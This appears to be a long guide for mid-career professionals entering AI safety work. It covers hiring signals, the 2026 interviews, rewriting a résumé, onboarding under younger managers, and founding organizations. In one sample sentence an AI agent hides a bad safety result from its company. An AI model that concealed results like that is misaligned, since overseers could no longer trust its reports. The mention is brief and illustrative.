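Some professionals have the skills but no work that people in the field can check. They need a program, such as SPAR, the Saturday Studio or a fellowship, that gives them finished work and someone who will vouch for it. According to the unsigned analysis of MATS's selection, references from people at AI safety organizations carried more weight than any other kind. Outsiders may therefore do better to finish a part-time project with a mentor in the field before applying to a selective fellowship.

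Professionals make contacts by spending time with people who work in the field, and who attends an event matters more than its subject. ARENA's participants said they learned most about the wider field over shared lunches and dinners. An experienced person can get some of this from a conference or a mixer such as LISA's *How can I make AI go well?*, which was for professionals considering a move.

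If money is the obstacle, a paid fellowship or a transition grant can help. Even a free program may use up a full year's allowance of annual leave.

A hypothetical hospital operations director with two children has finished an introductory course, and six employers have rejected her without an interview. She already has the skills for the jobs she wants and knows a fair amount about the field, but nobody in it knows her or has seen her work. Two advising calls, a weekend workshop and a project done on Saturdays would take her perhaps ten days, and she could keep her job. MATS's research tracks would take twelve weeks and prepare her for work she doesn't want.

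Doing another program does not always help. In Clay's data, 11% of fellows went on to another fellowship. Some may have needed it, but anyone who finishes a program and still gets no interviews should ask two or three employers what is missing before applying to another.

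## Becoming a credible candidate from outside the field

When six employers reject an experienced hospital operations director without an interview, it is partly because so many people apply. Reading the 670 applications for one special projects role would take under six hours at 30 seconds each, the speed one interviewee reported in 2026, and about 56 hours at five minutes each. A commenter on *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* pointed out that an employer with 300 to 500 applicants can take the best one and turn away many who are about as capable. Some rejections are therefore not evidence that the applicant was unsuitable.

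When a candidate is rejected in the first round every time, their résumé is a more likely cause than bad luck. Someone with 30 seconds to read it looks for employers and job titles they recognize, and a hospital and its job titles are probably not among them.

### The argument that context is missing

In April 2025, gergo argued that many experienced applicants have the skills for a job but lack context. Dozens of them had told gergo similar stories at effective altruism conferences. They had taken an introductory course, decided to change career and applied for very competitive jobs. Employers rejected them early without giving a reason, even for posts more junior than their current ones.

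A highly skilled professional applied to be chief of staff at Open Philanthropy, was rejected in the first round and didn't understand why. Shortly afterward, they attended a conference and told gergo that they now understood.

gergo doesn't think context explains every rejection, and suggests a rough way to tell. People who keep reaching the later rounds will probably get a job eventually and need patience. People who have the right skills but never get that far may lack context, or may have it and fail to show it.

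According to gergo, hiring managers consider whether a candidate understands the risks, has thought hard about when advanced AI might arrive, and would fit in. They also wonder how much time they would spend arguing with the person about strategy. gergo expects managers to fill many senior posts with less experienced people who already share their view of the problem, partly because managers assume that older people's minds are harder to change.

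### Does context predict good work, or only membership?

Some of what gergo counts as context would clearly help in the job. A chief of staff who doesn't know how the organization expects to reduce risk can't tell which of two urgent requests matters more. Other items, such as appearing in the community's directories or knowing who its best-known opponents are, mostly show that someone has spent time in the community. When Chris Leong commented that no job seeker needed to look up one of those opponents, gergo agreed to take the name off the list.

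David Kristoffersson, a hiring manager, doesn't need applicants to know the field's vocabulary. He wants them to understand that AI might develop very fast, but doesn't mind if they have never heard the phrase "takeoff speed". He thinks people enjoy using a group's language because it shows that they belong.

One applicant's experience suggests that signs of membership in the effective altruism community matter by themselves. In *Organizations prioritising neat signals of EA alignment might systematically miss good candidates*, a structural engineer and project manager with 18 years' experience describes applying for six junior operations jobs at organizations connected to the movement. Only one replied, and it rejected him before an interview. He had followed effective altruism for four years and changed career because of it, and he said so when application forms asked. But he had no forum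 posts, courses or shared contacts. He later reported a much more positive response once he had more of these signs.

His management skills can hardly have changed much in that time, so employers were probably responding to the signals. He may also have learned something while acquiring those signals, and written better applications. This is one person's account, and it concerns effective altruism in general, not AI safety.

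The argument that context improves performance is strongest for jobs with a lot of discretion, such as grantmaking. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026), a review of about three years of posts on hiring, found a similar division within operations. Organizations can typically hire finance and legal staff from outside the field, but usually want people who know the field to manage programs or recruit.

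Employers may also treat membership in the AI safety community as evidence of commitment. A commenter on *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* wrote that, in their own job outside AI, they understood their employer's product and why it existed but didn't think much of it and would leave for something better. The commenter thought a long history in the AI safety community makes leaving less likely. But someone who gave up a good career last year to work on AI safety may be just as committed without that history.

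Nobody has published the test that would settle whether context predicts job performance, in which an employer would rate applicants' context, hire some who scored badly, and compare all the hires' work a year later. It seems reasonable to expect that context predicts performance in jobs that involve choosing what an organization does, but that in jobs like payroll it shows little more than membership in the field. Employers may not distinguish between these kinds of jobs when they assess applicants.

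### What 25 people said about hiring in 2026

The fullest account of how the process looks from outside comes from 25 interviews in 2026, with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter AI safety and 7 people who led organizations or worked on finding talent. The two interviewers had already published a small study of hiring for operations and management roles, and most of the 18 professionals came through the outreach that followed it.

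The professionals had worked for 15 years on average, and some for more than 30, in fields such as technology, law, government and healthcare. Thirteen called the move into AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. Most reported spending hundreds of hours on applications, courses, conferences and mentoring, and seven eventually could no longer justify continuing.

Seven of the professionals thought employers were too cautious. Some organizations openly preferred leaving a post empty to risking a bad hire, and one experienced person met high barriers even when offering to volunteer. A senior professional applying to manage a small team went through eight stages over eight months, including two work tests totaling eight hours, several interviews with leaders and a work trial. This was more than they would expect for a higher post in another industry. Another applicant spent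 weeks on applications and tests, then found that the final interviewer didn't know their earlier answers.

The interviewers estimated how much time goes into unsuccessful applications. If 500 people each spend four hours applying for a job, they spend 2,000 hours in total, and only four of those hours are the successful applicant's. Even if nine in ten applications took almost no effort, the serious candidates would still lose about 200 hours in total, or five working weeks.

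Applicants often couldn't tell what employers were looking for. Nine said they didn't know which signals mattered, and three organizations admitted they had trouble reading credentials from outside the field. Five people on the hiring side described questions about values that measured familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate had attended. One organization asked a recruiter to screen for "taste", judgment and a unique online presence, but didn't define any of them. A product manager heard that building something would show initiative, but nobody could say what to build or who would be impressed.

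The evidence about work tests is mixed. One organization found that candidates with impressive operations résumés did surprisingly badly in trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled by setting priorities, being thorough and thinking independently. This is a good reason to test people before judging their résumés. But another organization tested candidates on one skill for a job whose description centered on a different one. In eight accounts, interviewers were still learning to assess candidates for jobs outside research, and some of them relied heavily on AI-generated questions.

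Seven interviewees wanted better feedback. Without it, rejected candidates can't tell whether they lacked a skill, applied at a bad time, or explained a strength badly. One organization now gives group feedback to the candidates rejected at each stage, which takes far less work than writing to everyone. Employers also hear little criticism from applicants. One applicant withheld criticism because the organization might later act as a reference and was in close contact with other possible employers.

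Interviewees disagreed about the quality of applicants. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who looked ready to advance. Zurek had heard that hundreds apply for many generalist jobs but almost none meet the employer's expectations. Both could be true if many candidates look good on paper but few do well on a test. The employers may also have been hiring for very different jobs.

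These interviews can show what kinds of problems occur, but not how often, because people who respond to an article about a broken hiring route are more likely to have had trouble with it. The interviewers didn't separate those who had found work from those still looking, and saw no applications they could check the accounts against. They had been trying to enter the field themselves and were developing a possible solution, so they had reasons to find a problem. Only seven interviewees were on the hiring side, so the evidence that employers are cautious comes mainly from the candidates kept out by that caution.

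### Why employers hesitate

A manager usually catches a junior employee's mistakes before they do much harm. A chief operating officer hires people, sets rules and controls money, often with nobody checking, so a bad one can ruin the organization, as the Lateral Workshop announcement warns. Firing that person may not end the trouble because, as gergo notes, funders can take a dismissal as a sign of bad management. The shortage of supervisors that MATS found makes employers even more cautious when hiring for research jobs.

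Employers also have reasons to distrust résumés, and that distrust hurts honest applicants too. Recruiters in the 2026 interviews described applications that matched the job description too closely to be authentic, and one had spoken to candidates who couldn't discuss the experience they had listed.

Some employers misread genuine experience. Several people told a public health worker with more than 20 years in the field, mostly in government, that former officials are too rigid for AI safety. Yet public health staff regularly have to act on new problems with too little information and money, and young organizations need people with a similar ability.

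Employers who want to hire outsiders can still find it hard to ask for them. Ben West, who hires generalists, described the difficulties in a comment on *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*. Advertising for people who *can* do a task mostly tests applicants' confidence, while advertising for people who *have* done it excludes those who could learn. West gets good suggestions when asking trusted contacts for highly skilled people, but this limits hiring to people those contacts know.

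The argument against this caution is that leaving a post empty also does harm. Without a head of operations, for example, a group may be unable to take on more researchers. A commenter who had worked in heavily regulated finance said that firms there mostly accept bad hires as a normal part of business and worry more about unfilled jobs. Several interviewees found it odd that people in the field were willing to fund risky projects but so reluctant to take risks on staff, especially when they think they have little time.

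Which side is right depends on how much damage the person could do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that searching for another six months would cut the chance of a bad hire from 30% to 20%. The delay would lose an average of 4.8 months of good work (80% of six months). For a 10-point reduction in risk to justify that loss, the difference between a good hire and a bad one must be worth more than 48 months of good work. That is plausible for an executive who could wreck a team of thirty, but hard to believe for an events manager whom the organization could replace after three months.

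### What Lateral's reviewers noticed

Jacob Brinton, who helped choose among the Lateral Workshop's applicants, wrote that clear competence in an existing career improved an applicant's chances, but that thoughtful applicants could make up for a thinner record. The reviewers decided to interview nearly everyone who explained the field's priorities clearly.

Brinton noted that some of the risks that worry applicants are real, but that neighboring fields are better equipped to handle them. Brinton advised applicants to look at neglected risks, since companies and governments already put more effort into the harms AI causes today. Reviewers preferred a step-by-step explanation of how a harm would happen to general statements of concern, and they marked down applicants who seemed to be guessing the correct answer.

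When a form asked about strengths, some applicants repeated their résumés. Brinton thought they hadn't realized that a small field may need different skills from the ones that got them their current jobs. The reviewers liked signs of commitment that took effort, such as setting up a Saturday reading group or taking time off work to study. They tried to ignore bad formatting, but hard-to-read résumés still did worse.

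Applications written by language models consistently did worse. The organizers had discouraged such help but not banned it. Brinton thought the models made people sound alike, in their reasoning as well as their tone. Weak applications improved slightly but stayed far below the standard, while good ones became more average and reviewers were more likely to miss their ideas. Reviewers could only judge the cases they recognized, so skillful use may have gone unnoticed. It is safer to write the answers unaided and use a model, if at all, to find errors.

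Brinton admits that reviewers probably misread a handful of good candidates. The advice is also about getting into a free weekend workshop, and an employer filling an operations job may care more about a work test than about an applicant's view of neglected risks. Still, the feedback is unusually specific in a field where most applicants get none. It also shows how early applicants are screened, since a workshop meant to help people understand the field's priorities mostly admitted those who could already explain them.

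### Five steps, and one rewritten résumé entry

Suppose the hospital operations director wants to run operations at a research nonprofit with 25 staff.

To learn the nonprofit's priorities, she could start with a few of its researchers' reports and their personal blogs, which usually explain more than the official website. She could then write 150 words on what could go wrong and what the organization does about it. "AI needs responsible governance" is too general because it would fit any employer. A better version might begin: "AI companies increasingly use AI agents for safety research. If an agent hides a bad result, the company may release a model it should have held back." If she can't go on to explain how this nonprofit's work would help, she needs to read more.

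West advises candidates to show that they can already do the job well, and one way is to produce a relevant piece of work. The director could draft a plan for hiring ten researchers in six months, including who would interview them and what the nonprofit would stop doing to make time. Before starting, she should ask someone in a similar job whether they would find the plan useful, so that she isn't guessing as the product manager was.

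Volunteering can produce stronger evidence because an organization uses the work, but it may take months. Emily Marais, a freelance web designer, redesigned an events page for one AI safety group and a whole website for another. After about six months she had promising leads but no paid contract in the field. An unpaid project should therefore have an agreed end date and a result the volunteer can show.

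**Feedback from someone in the field.** The director needs someone who has hired or managed people in AI safety to review her work. She should correct what they criticize and send the new version back, so that they also see how she responds. She can also get feedback in interviews. gergo recommends asking for it before the conversation ends, because employers often refuse to give it by email after a rejection. In one unusually good response, the interviewer told a senior applicant which skills he lacked, then arranged a second call to discuss where he might fit better and gave him several contacts.

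**Translate past achievements.** This is the director's current résumé entry:

> I was Director of Operations at Northgate Hospital from 2015 to 2026, responsible for perioperative services at two sites. I led people from several disciplines through a transformation program that produced efficiency savings and lasting improvements in compliance.

And this is the new one:

> Director of Operations, Northgate Hospital (1,900 staff), 2015–2026. Opened a day-surgery unit from nothing in nine months. Set up payroll, purchasing and schedules, and hired 24 people with one assistant and no recruiter; 21 were still there two years later. Found that nurses were signing safety checks before doing them, because the software held back the next patient's file until they completed the form. Worked with them to change it, and early signing fell from one check in four to one in fifty.

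The old entry could describe hundreds of hospital managers, and few people outside medicine know what "perioperative" means. The new one leaves out her largest responsibilities and describes the small unit, because a team of 24 is close to the nonprofit's size. It also addresses any doubt the employer has about whether she can work without a big organization's support. The safety checks show that she notices when people follow a rule only on paper.

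The entry doesn't mention AI. If she had filled it with phrases from the advertisement, it would look like the résumés recruiters have learned to distrust. A former colleague could confirm the figures, and she could talk for ten minutes about how she found the problem with the forms.

A referral can help because many jobs are never publicly advertised. gergo guesses that 30% to 50% of paid roles are filled without advertising, for example through referrals or volunteer work that becomes a job. Conor Barnes, commenting on gergo's essay, put the figure above 80% for senior hires and around 20% for junior ones. Both estimates are impressions and concern effective altruism organizations more broadly, but they suggest that someone who only answers advertisements will miss many of the jobs at her level.

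References from trusted colleagues matter a lot for advertised jobs too, but the employers MATS interviewed gave little weight to academic references because "every professor says their students are brilliant". Employers may discount praise from the hospital's chief executive for the same reason, even if it is sincere. The director can get a more useful reference by asking the person who reviewed her hiring plan to tell the nonprofit what was wrong with the first draft, how she fixed it, and whether they would want to work with her.

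## Joining a younger organization: rank, management and culture

Suppose the 25-person nonprofit hires the hospital operations director. Her hospital employed 1,900 people and had a written procedure for almost everything. Her new title is operations lead, her manager is 31, and the expenses policy is a chat message from last year. In her second week, a junior researcher tells her in front of everyone that her plan for office security makes no sense. She could easily take this as disrespect, but her colleagues talk to the founder the same way.

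### Taking a lower title

Some experienced people mind a lower title less than having little to do. A commenter in the online discussion *Reflections on “Status Handcuffs” over one’s career* argued that organizations connected to effective altruism can't or won't use the skills of experienced professionals, and push them into entry-level jobs. The commenter saw this as the problem, rather than people's unwillingness to take a step down.

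A manager in another discussion used an invented example to show how the same situation can look to an employer. An organization hires a very experienced office manager, who starts proposing new personnel policies. The boss never checked whether the new hire was good at writing such policies, and has no time to comment on them. The new hire gets bored and upset, then leaves, and the boss resolves to hire someone junior next time. The manager who gave the example thought it realistic and suspected that many organizations had been through something similar, but still leaned toward hiring overqualified people, at least where someone had the skill to manage them.

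*Thoughts on being overqualified for EA positions* makes a stronger case for hiring overqualified people. Startups often do well early on because unusually good engineers fix problems quickly, then struggle after filling the same jobs with people who are merely "correctly qualified". The essay also warns against judging a job by the size of the organization. Far fewer people read a small forum than browse Amazon's home and garden pages, but improving the forum might do more good.

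The startup argument works best when someone can use their extra ability without taking up much of anyone else's time. An engineer can fix a fault without being assigned to it, but an office manager who drafts a parental leave policy needs a director to read it before it can be introduced. Before accepting a junior title, an applicant could ask which parts of the work they could change and whose approval they would need.

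Sometimes the organization doesn't know what it wants. One of the professionals interviewed in 2026, who had about fifteen years' experience in senior digital product jobs, described organizations that could not find any use for people with those skills after they arrived. Five interviewees from outside the field had seen job descriptions that seemed to combine whatever tasks nobody else was doing. The title of such a job describes the work so vaguely that two people could interpret it quite differently.

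### Missing procedures, open criticism and close ties

In a young organization, a newcomer can't always tell whether a missing procedure is an oversight or a choice. The founders may have forgotten to write an expenses policy, or they may have tried one and found that it took more time than it saved. If nobody kept a record, as in the six-year-old group mentioned earlier, the only way to find out is to ask, which is worth doing before writing a new policy.

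People in AI safety also expect to challenge one another regardless of rank. This can shock a surgeon or law partner whose juniors raised objections in private, if at all. Newcomers can question the director's plans too, though they may not feel able to for a while.

But people don't welcome every criticism. One commenter disputed that employees love hearing from an outsider what they are doing wrong, and argued that an experienced hire whose colleagues ignore their advice isn't necessarily overqualified and may simply be a poor leader. Insiders can also be cautious about criticizing. *Senior EA ops roles*, written anonymously by a manager, says organizations get a lot wrong when they hire senior operations staff. The manager kept the criticism general and asked readers not to work out who wrote it, because it could hurt the people who had prompted it.

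Ties between staff and funders are another reason for caution. In March 2025, Gooen wrote in *Ozzie Gooen's Quick takes* that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) seemed to him to have funded most effective altruist activity. He thought people in the movement somewhat assumed that its leaders were partly accountable to them, and that the leaders would mostly disagree. He was writing about effective altruism as a whole, but the same funder is the largest in AI safety. When a field has one main funder, a grantmaker may well be an employee's former colleague or friend.

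Former civil servants and lawyers are used to declaring personal and financial interests, but a young organization may have no rule about it. A newcomer could propose a one-page register of who has a personal or financial tie to a funder, supplier or job candidate. It would help to present this as ordinary practice, since colleagues who have known each other for years may otherwise take it as an accusation.

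### The dispute about age

In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, most of them under 30. Nearly all had responded to a post on LessWrong, so the sample may overrepresent the forum's users. It also leaves out generalists and people who joined the field this year. In a 2024 survey of 2,078 people in effective altruism, the median age was 31, up from 25 in 2014. An experienced professional who joins an AI safety organization will therefore probably be older than most colleagues, and quite possibly older than their manager.

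People disagree about whether those colleagues are prejudiced. One commenter wrote that many young people assume older people are closed-minded, unable to learn and hard to work with. The commenter had often encountered this bias in effective altruism.

Patrick Gruban, who had just turned 50, replied that he couldn't relate to this. He had to learn the subject and how people in a younger community communicate, but the move felt much like any other change of field. He found people receptive to his ideas as long as he was open to theirs.

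Gruban has also written that hiring can favor younger candidates, because parents have less time for the retreats and volunteering that some organizations treat as signs of commitment, and because timed work tests seem to reward quick reasoning over accumulated knowledge. Through his work at Successif, he has heard from professionals who felt that, once they started a job, leaders with little management experience ignored their expertise. He had plenty of free time to explore the field himself, unlike many people his age.

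An employer could disadvantage older applicants without disliking them, and then treat the few it hires well. That would make Gruban's experience and the commenter's complaint compatible, but two people's accounts can't show how common prejudice is. Researchers could measure it by sending employers pairs of applications that differ only in the year of graduation.

Some older hires may feel out of place because of their politics. The commenter who complained of age bias also thought fitting in meant signaling left-leaning, atheist and globalist values. In the survey by Berg and colleagues, only four alignment researchers called themselves conservative. Gruban found political differences less of a problem in AI safety nonprofits than in others. It took him some time to realize he could be the only person in the room with a different view and still be welcome.

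Other applicants hear that they are overqualified. One recalled interviewers asking why they had left a job for one with a lower title, as if the move needed an excuse. The applicant suspected that other employers had rejected them over the move without asking about it, though probably more often outside effective altruism than within it. "Overqualified" may be a polite way to say "old", but it can also mean that the employer fears the person will get bored and leave. An applicant can address that fear by explaining which parts of the old job they are happy to give up and how long they expect to stay.

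Former government staff face a stereotype that they are too rigid. A public health worker who had worked in federal, state and local government heard this from several people, in general conversations about changing career and about particular projects, but never about a specific job. These people were therefore judging a whole profession, without comparing anyone's habits with what a job required. The worker agreed that some government offices are too rigid. They also noticed that many job advertisements ask for startup experience, although people learn to cope with uncertainty in many other settings.

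This stereotype conflicts with what employers told MATS about the value of government experience. An official who has spent ten years processing permits may well depend on rules, while one who ran the response to an outbreak has probably had to act without them. An interviewer can find out by asking the candidate about a time when the rules didn't cover the problem.

### How well outsiders perform

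No known study examines how well experienced outsiders perform in AI safety. Research on investment banks and German companies gives some idea of what can go wrong, though their staff differ from career changers in important ways.

In *Paying More to Get Less*, Bidwell (2011) analyzed 2003–2009 personnel records from the US investment banking arm of a financial company, covering 5,260 workers and 7,129 periods in a job. He compared people hired from outside with people promoted into similar jobs, accounting for rank, type of work and location.

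The promoted workers got better performance ratings for the first two years, after which the two groups converged. Bidwell followed individuals and found that the outsiders improved, so the gap didn't close merely because the weakest ones left. The outsiders had more education and experience, and the bank initially paid them about 18% more than promoted workers. But they were forced out at a 61% higher rate and resigned at a 21% higher rate. These differences affected many people, because from 2006 the bank lost about 10% of the workers in the sample each year to forced exits and another 10% to resignations.

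Outsiders had a lower average mostly because more of them performed poorly. They were much more likely than internal candidates to score below the median, but only slightly less likely to get the top rating. Hiring from outside is therefore riskier, but an employer can still get someone excellent.

Bidwell also found that people who changed rank and department at the same time did worse than other internal movers, and often no better than outsiders. Someone who moves into AI safety changes employer and subject at once, and sometimes the kind of work too, so catching up could take longer than two years. In Time's *Why External Hires Get Paid More, and Perform Worse, than Internal Staff* (2012), Bidwell warns workers that their skills are often "much less portable than you think they are."

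His comparison applies only when an employer has someone to promote. A nonprofit with no operations staff doesn't, and its alternatives to a mid-career hire may be a recent graduate or an empty post. A young organization also has fewer systems to learn than a bank, although more of its knowledge is undocumented. The higher pay may not apply either, since many career changers take a pay cut.

Research on stock analysts suggests that where people move makes a large difference. *Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) studied analysts whom a trade magazine had ranked among the best in their industry, based on the views of professional investors who used their reports. A companion article, *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004), describes the sample as 1,052 analysts at 78 US investment banks from 1988 to 1996.

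Analysts who changed banks usually stayed in New York and covered the same industry for the same clients, but their performance still fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered five years later. The decline was steepest for analysts who joined banks with fewer resources and those who moved alone. For analysts who moved between similar banks, it lasted two years. Those who joined a bank with more resources, or brought teammates along, showed no significant decline.

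The 2004 article gives an example of what people lose. An analyst who had left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank spent three days trying to get information from a company that an assistant at Merrill would have obtained in under an hour. The hospital operations director may have a similar experience the first time she needs a contract checked or a computer repaired. Her record at the hospital was partly the work of its legal department and IT staff.

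Other results may apply less well. The investors who ranked the analysts could have been responding partly to a bank's name or its sales team, and nobody ranks operations directors like this. Groysberg and colleagues also report that resentful coworkers withheld information from the new stars, partly because of the stars' pay. An AI safety nonprofit that pays a newcomer on the same scale as everyone else should have less of this trouble. The article also claims that stars are slow to give up old methods because those methods made them successful. This seems more likely to apply to a senior professional in any field.

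A younger manager can also cause friction. Kunze and Menges (2017), in *Younger supervisors, older subordinates*, surveyed 61 German companies. The sample included 7,802 employees, and 175 top managers rated their own company's performance against its competitors (Cambridge Judge Business School, *Mind the (‘age-inverse’) gap in the workplace*, 2016). In about a quarter of the working relationships, the manager was the younger person (Fradera, *Young bosses supervising older workers fosters resentment, harms performance*, 2016).

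Staff reported more anger, fear and disgust where the age gap between younger managers and the older people they supervised was wider. The Columbian's *Young bosses affect workers* reports 12% more negative emotions in companies with more younger managers of older employees. Companies with more of these emotions also performed worse, by their own managers' ratings, but only where people showed their feelings toward the supervisor.

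Silence still isn't a good solution. Fradera notes that suppressing emotions for a long time can lead to depression and poorer health. Kunze and Menges suggest that companies put less emphasis on where people should be in their careers at a given age. They don't recommend a return to promotion by age.

The survey can't show that the age gaps caused the poor results. A company in trouble might lose its older managers and anger its remaining employees for reasons unrelated to age. The German employees may also have resented a younger boss because they had expected to get the job themselves. A 50-year-old lawyer who chooses to join an organization run by 30-year-olds knows about the age gap in advance, and colleagues may not find it strange in a field where young managers are common. But people in AI safety speak openly, so others will probably notice if the lawyer does resent working under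 younger managers.

### Which habits to keep

Experienced people often join a growing organization to bring order to it, and they can easily introduce too much procedure. Careful procedures are worthwhile when a mistake would be serious or hard to undo, such as paying staff late or leaving a model unprotected, but they do harm when they slow down minor decisions that are easy to reverse.

In hiring, the operations director could bring the habit of agreeing on the questions and scoring before anyone meets a candidate. A commenter from regulated finance recommended a consistent process that others can check, followed by good performance management. A technology professional interviewed in 2026 had seen effective employers immediately make an offer to the first person who met every requirement. Either approach would help an organization that leaves jobs empty for months. But if her hospital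 required a business case, a grading panel and a four-week advertisement for each new post, copying that would be a mistake, because a good research engineer could accept another job before the panel met.

A monthly forecast that separates restricted grants from other money can prevent a crisis. Suppose the nonprofit has $3 million in the bank and spends $300,000 a month, but $1.2 million of the money is restricted to a single project that costs $60,000 a month. The other $1.8 million has to cover the remaining $240,000 a month, so it will run out in seven and a half months, not the ten that the totals suggest. The director might spot this in her first week, because hospitals also receive restricted money. A budget fixed until next January would be less helpful, since a company might release a model in March that the researchers urgently need to test.

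An organization runs into trouble when it is unclear who has the final say on what. If one researcher promises a journalist an early look at a security flaw while another promises the developer time to fix it, the organization will break one of the promises. A written rule that the research director decides when to publish would prevent this. Hospitals are right to require two signatures before staff give certain dangerous drugs, but the same rule for a $200 software subscription could leave three researchers waiting a week, which costs about $14,000 in salary if each earns $250,000 a year.

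### Steps for the first three months

No known study has tested ways of bringing experienced outsiders into AI safety organizations. The steps below are inferences from the bank and company studies and from people's complaints. A small organization can take all of them without spending much.

The employer and the new hire should agree in writing who decides what, ideally before the new hire resigns from their old job. For the hospital operations director, half a page would do:

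| Decision | Who decides | Whom they ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases under $1,000 | Whoever needs the item | Nobody |
| Hiring operations staff within the budget | Operations lead | The teams they will support |
| Office security rules | Operations lead | The researchers who must follow them |
| Ending a research project | Research director | Operations lead, about contracts and staff |
| Accepting money from a new funder | Executive director | The board and the operations lead |

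The table would have helped when the junior researcher objected in the second week. The researcher was entitled to object, because the operations lead is supposed to consult the people who must follow the security rules, but the lead still makes the decision. Her manager should support that decision in front of others, or change the table if she never really had the authority to make it.

A trial with a clear end lets both sides withdraw without much embarrassment. The nonprofit could pay her for ten days to plan how it would move 25 people into a new office, and agree with her in advance on what a good plan would contain. She could do this during annual leave, if her hospital contract allows other paid work. Since the outsiders Bidwell studied took two years to catch up, the employer should give more weight to what she asks and chooses to do first than to how much she already knows about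 AI. If a trial before the job is impossible, her first assignment can serve the same purpose, but by then she will have left her old job.

Each newcomer also needs a guide to the field who is not their manager. The guide can explain why two organizations distrust each other, what people are arguing about this month, and whether a blunt comment was meant to be rude. Meeting for two hours a week over three months would take 26 hours. A program manager with two years in the field could do this, which would spare the overworked senior researchers.

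A newcomer's meetings with their guide should go in the calendar from the start. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What It Takes to Make ‘Star’ Hires Pay Off* warns that the best employees are usually too busy for collaboration to "just happen". It also reports that analysts did better when they had more good colleagues, which is a reason to introduce a newcomer to the whole team early. The newcomer can help the guide too, since a 28-year-old new manager may have questions for someone who has managed people for twenty years.

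After 90 days, the manager and the new hire should review the written list together and discuss which decisions got stuck and who was waiting for whom. They should also discuss which of the newcomer's procedures have saved time and which ones colleagues quietly ignore. The manager should say whether it has been awkward to give instructions to someone older. The newcomer should say if the work is too junior, before they become bored enough to resign.

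Ninety days is too early to reach a final judgment on performance. A review at that point is usually more useful for changing the job, such as by giving the newcomer more authority over hiring or fewer tasks that nobody else wanted. If the newcomer and their manager already think the match is wrong, they can agree on an end date and a fair reference while former colleagues still remember the newcomer well.

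## Contributing without being hired: founding, advising, part-time work and donating

Experienced professionals can work on AI risk without a full-time employer in the field. Some start an organization, while others advise one or do paid work for it one day a week. Many more could stay in their profession and use their position or salary to help. Most of these routes still require someone in the field to trust the newcomer with money, information or decisions.

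### Founding an organization

Kidd (2025) argues in *AI safety undervalues founders* that AI safety gives too much status to researchers and too little to people who build organizations. At MATS, which he helped build, fellowship applications were growing 1.8-fold a year, while the amount of research talent put to work was growing only 1.25-fold. He wants more organizations that can take people on. He acknowledges a conflict of interest because he is a founder himself.

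One commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* argued that a new employee adds only the difference between their work and that of the next-best candidate, while an organization might not exist without its founder. Tyler Whitmer's legal nonprofit is a good example, since no other nonprofit was going to court specifically for safe AI development.

The argument is much weaker for a founder who copies existing work. Another commenter warned against starting the fifth group that tests models or the fourth that studies their inner workings. Such a group mostly competes with the others for staff and grants. Ten groups of three people also need ten boards, ten sets of accounts and ten research supervisors, who are already scarce.

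Outsiders may also choose the wrong thing to build. One commenter recommended founding only after some experience in the field, noting that founders constantly have to judge what is worth doing, often without a mentor or clear feedback when they are wrong. They struggled to think of a successful organization without a highly experienced co-founder. Someone else asked whether Apollo Research had such a co-founder when it started.

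An experienced manager can avoid much of this problem by founding with a researcher. *What new AI safety orgs get wrong about operations* describes founders who end up coordinating everything themselves. Researchers who start organizations often fill the most visible gaps first, even though they most need someone to take over operations so they can return to research. A manager who co-founds the organization could run operations from the first day.

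### Age and experience among founders

People can build fast-growing companies in middle age. *Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (Azoulay, Jones and colleagues, 2020) used US records of firms, workers and owners, and found that founders of the fastest-growing one in a thousand new companies were 45 on average when they founded them. The average was similar in high-technology industries, and experience in the same industry predicted much greater success.

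The study covers businesses with owners, so it provides no direct evidence about nonprofits, which can grow by pleasing a funder without reducing any risk. The finding about industry experience should also worry career changers, because a 45-year-old lawyer who founds an alignment laboratory is the right age but lacks the industry experience.

Andersson (2020), in *How Valuable is Experience*, studied would-be nonprofit founders who had attended a workshop in Kansas City. Of the 118 who had launched or given up, 40 had launched. Age made no significant difference. People who had started an organization before had about 3.4 times the odds of launching, and each additional founder roughly doubled the odds.

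Experience managing a nonprofit had no significant effect either, but only 32 people had any. It was estimated to double the odds, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. *Factors contributing to the early failure of small new charity start-ups* (Bennett, 2016) used a larger sample of 182 British charities that closed within two years and 356 that survived. Charities run by people who had worked in the sector before were significantly more likely to survive. Both studies relied on self-reports from founders and managers.

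Experienced people commonly start nonprofits. *Six Ways Non-Profit Entrepreneurs are Distinct from "Traditional" Entrepreneurs* (Fetsch, 2015) reports that founders are 53 on average when they start, and that about 84% of nonprofits survive five years. That rate excludes people who gave up before opening, as two-thirds of Andersson's sample did.

### Incubators and seed grants

BlueDot's Incubator Week lets two potential co-founders try working together before either quits their job. Its past cohorts had 50 participants and raised more than $10 million from outside funders, although money raised is weak evidence of useful work. BlueDot has also made 19 Seed Grants totaling $1.5 million, averaging about $79,000 each.

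Catalyze Impact, an incubator for AI safety organizations, reported that it took eleven organizations through its first program in London in the winter of 2024–25, and that some soon received money from its donors. Its *AI Safety Seed Funding Network* connects those donors with new teams. Constellation runs a residency for founders who have already decided what to build. Applications for January 2027 have closed.

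| Program | Time and place | Money | What founders need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incubator Week | Five days in San Francisco; next date not announced | Expenses, plus up to $200,000 for a successful pitch | A possible co-founder and some AI safety context, but no idea |
| Seed Grants | The first 6 to 12 months of a project | $20,000–$200,000 | A project or organization to start |
| Seed Funding Network | No fixed program | About $50,000–$300,000 | A nonprofit team, usually from Catalyze's incubator |
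| Founders Residency | Six months in Berkeley, at least three days a week | None | A tested plan and, usually, funding |

Halcyon Futures may suit senior people better. According to the *Founder Toolkit*, a directory for founders, it finds leaders in business, policy and academia and helps them take on ambitious AI safety projects.

### Building after rejection, and how new organizations fail

In 2023, Marius Hobbhahn argued in *There should be more AI safety orgs* that organizations were rejecting too many good people. He thought someone could probably start a handful of new groups from the applicants in one unfinished hiring round.

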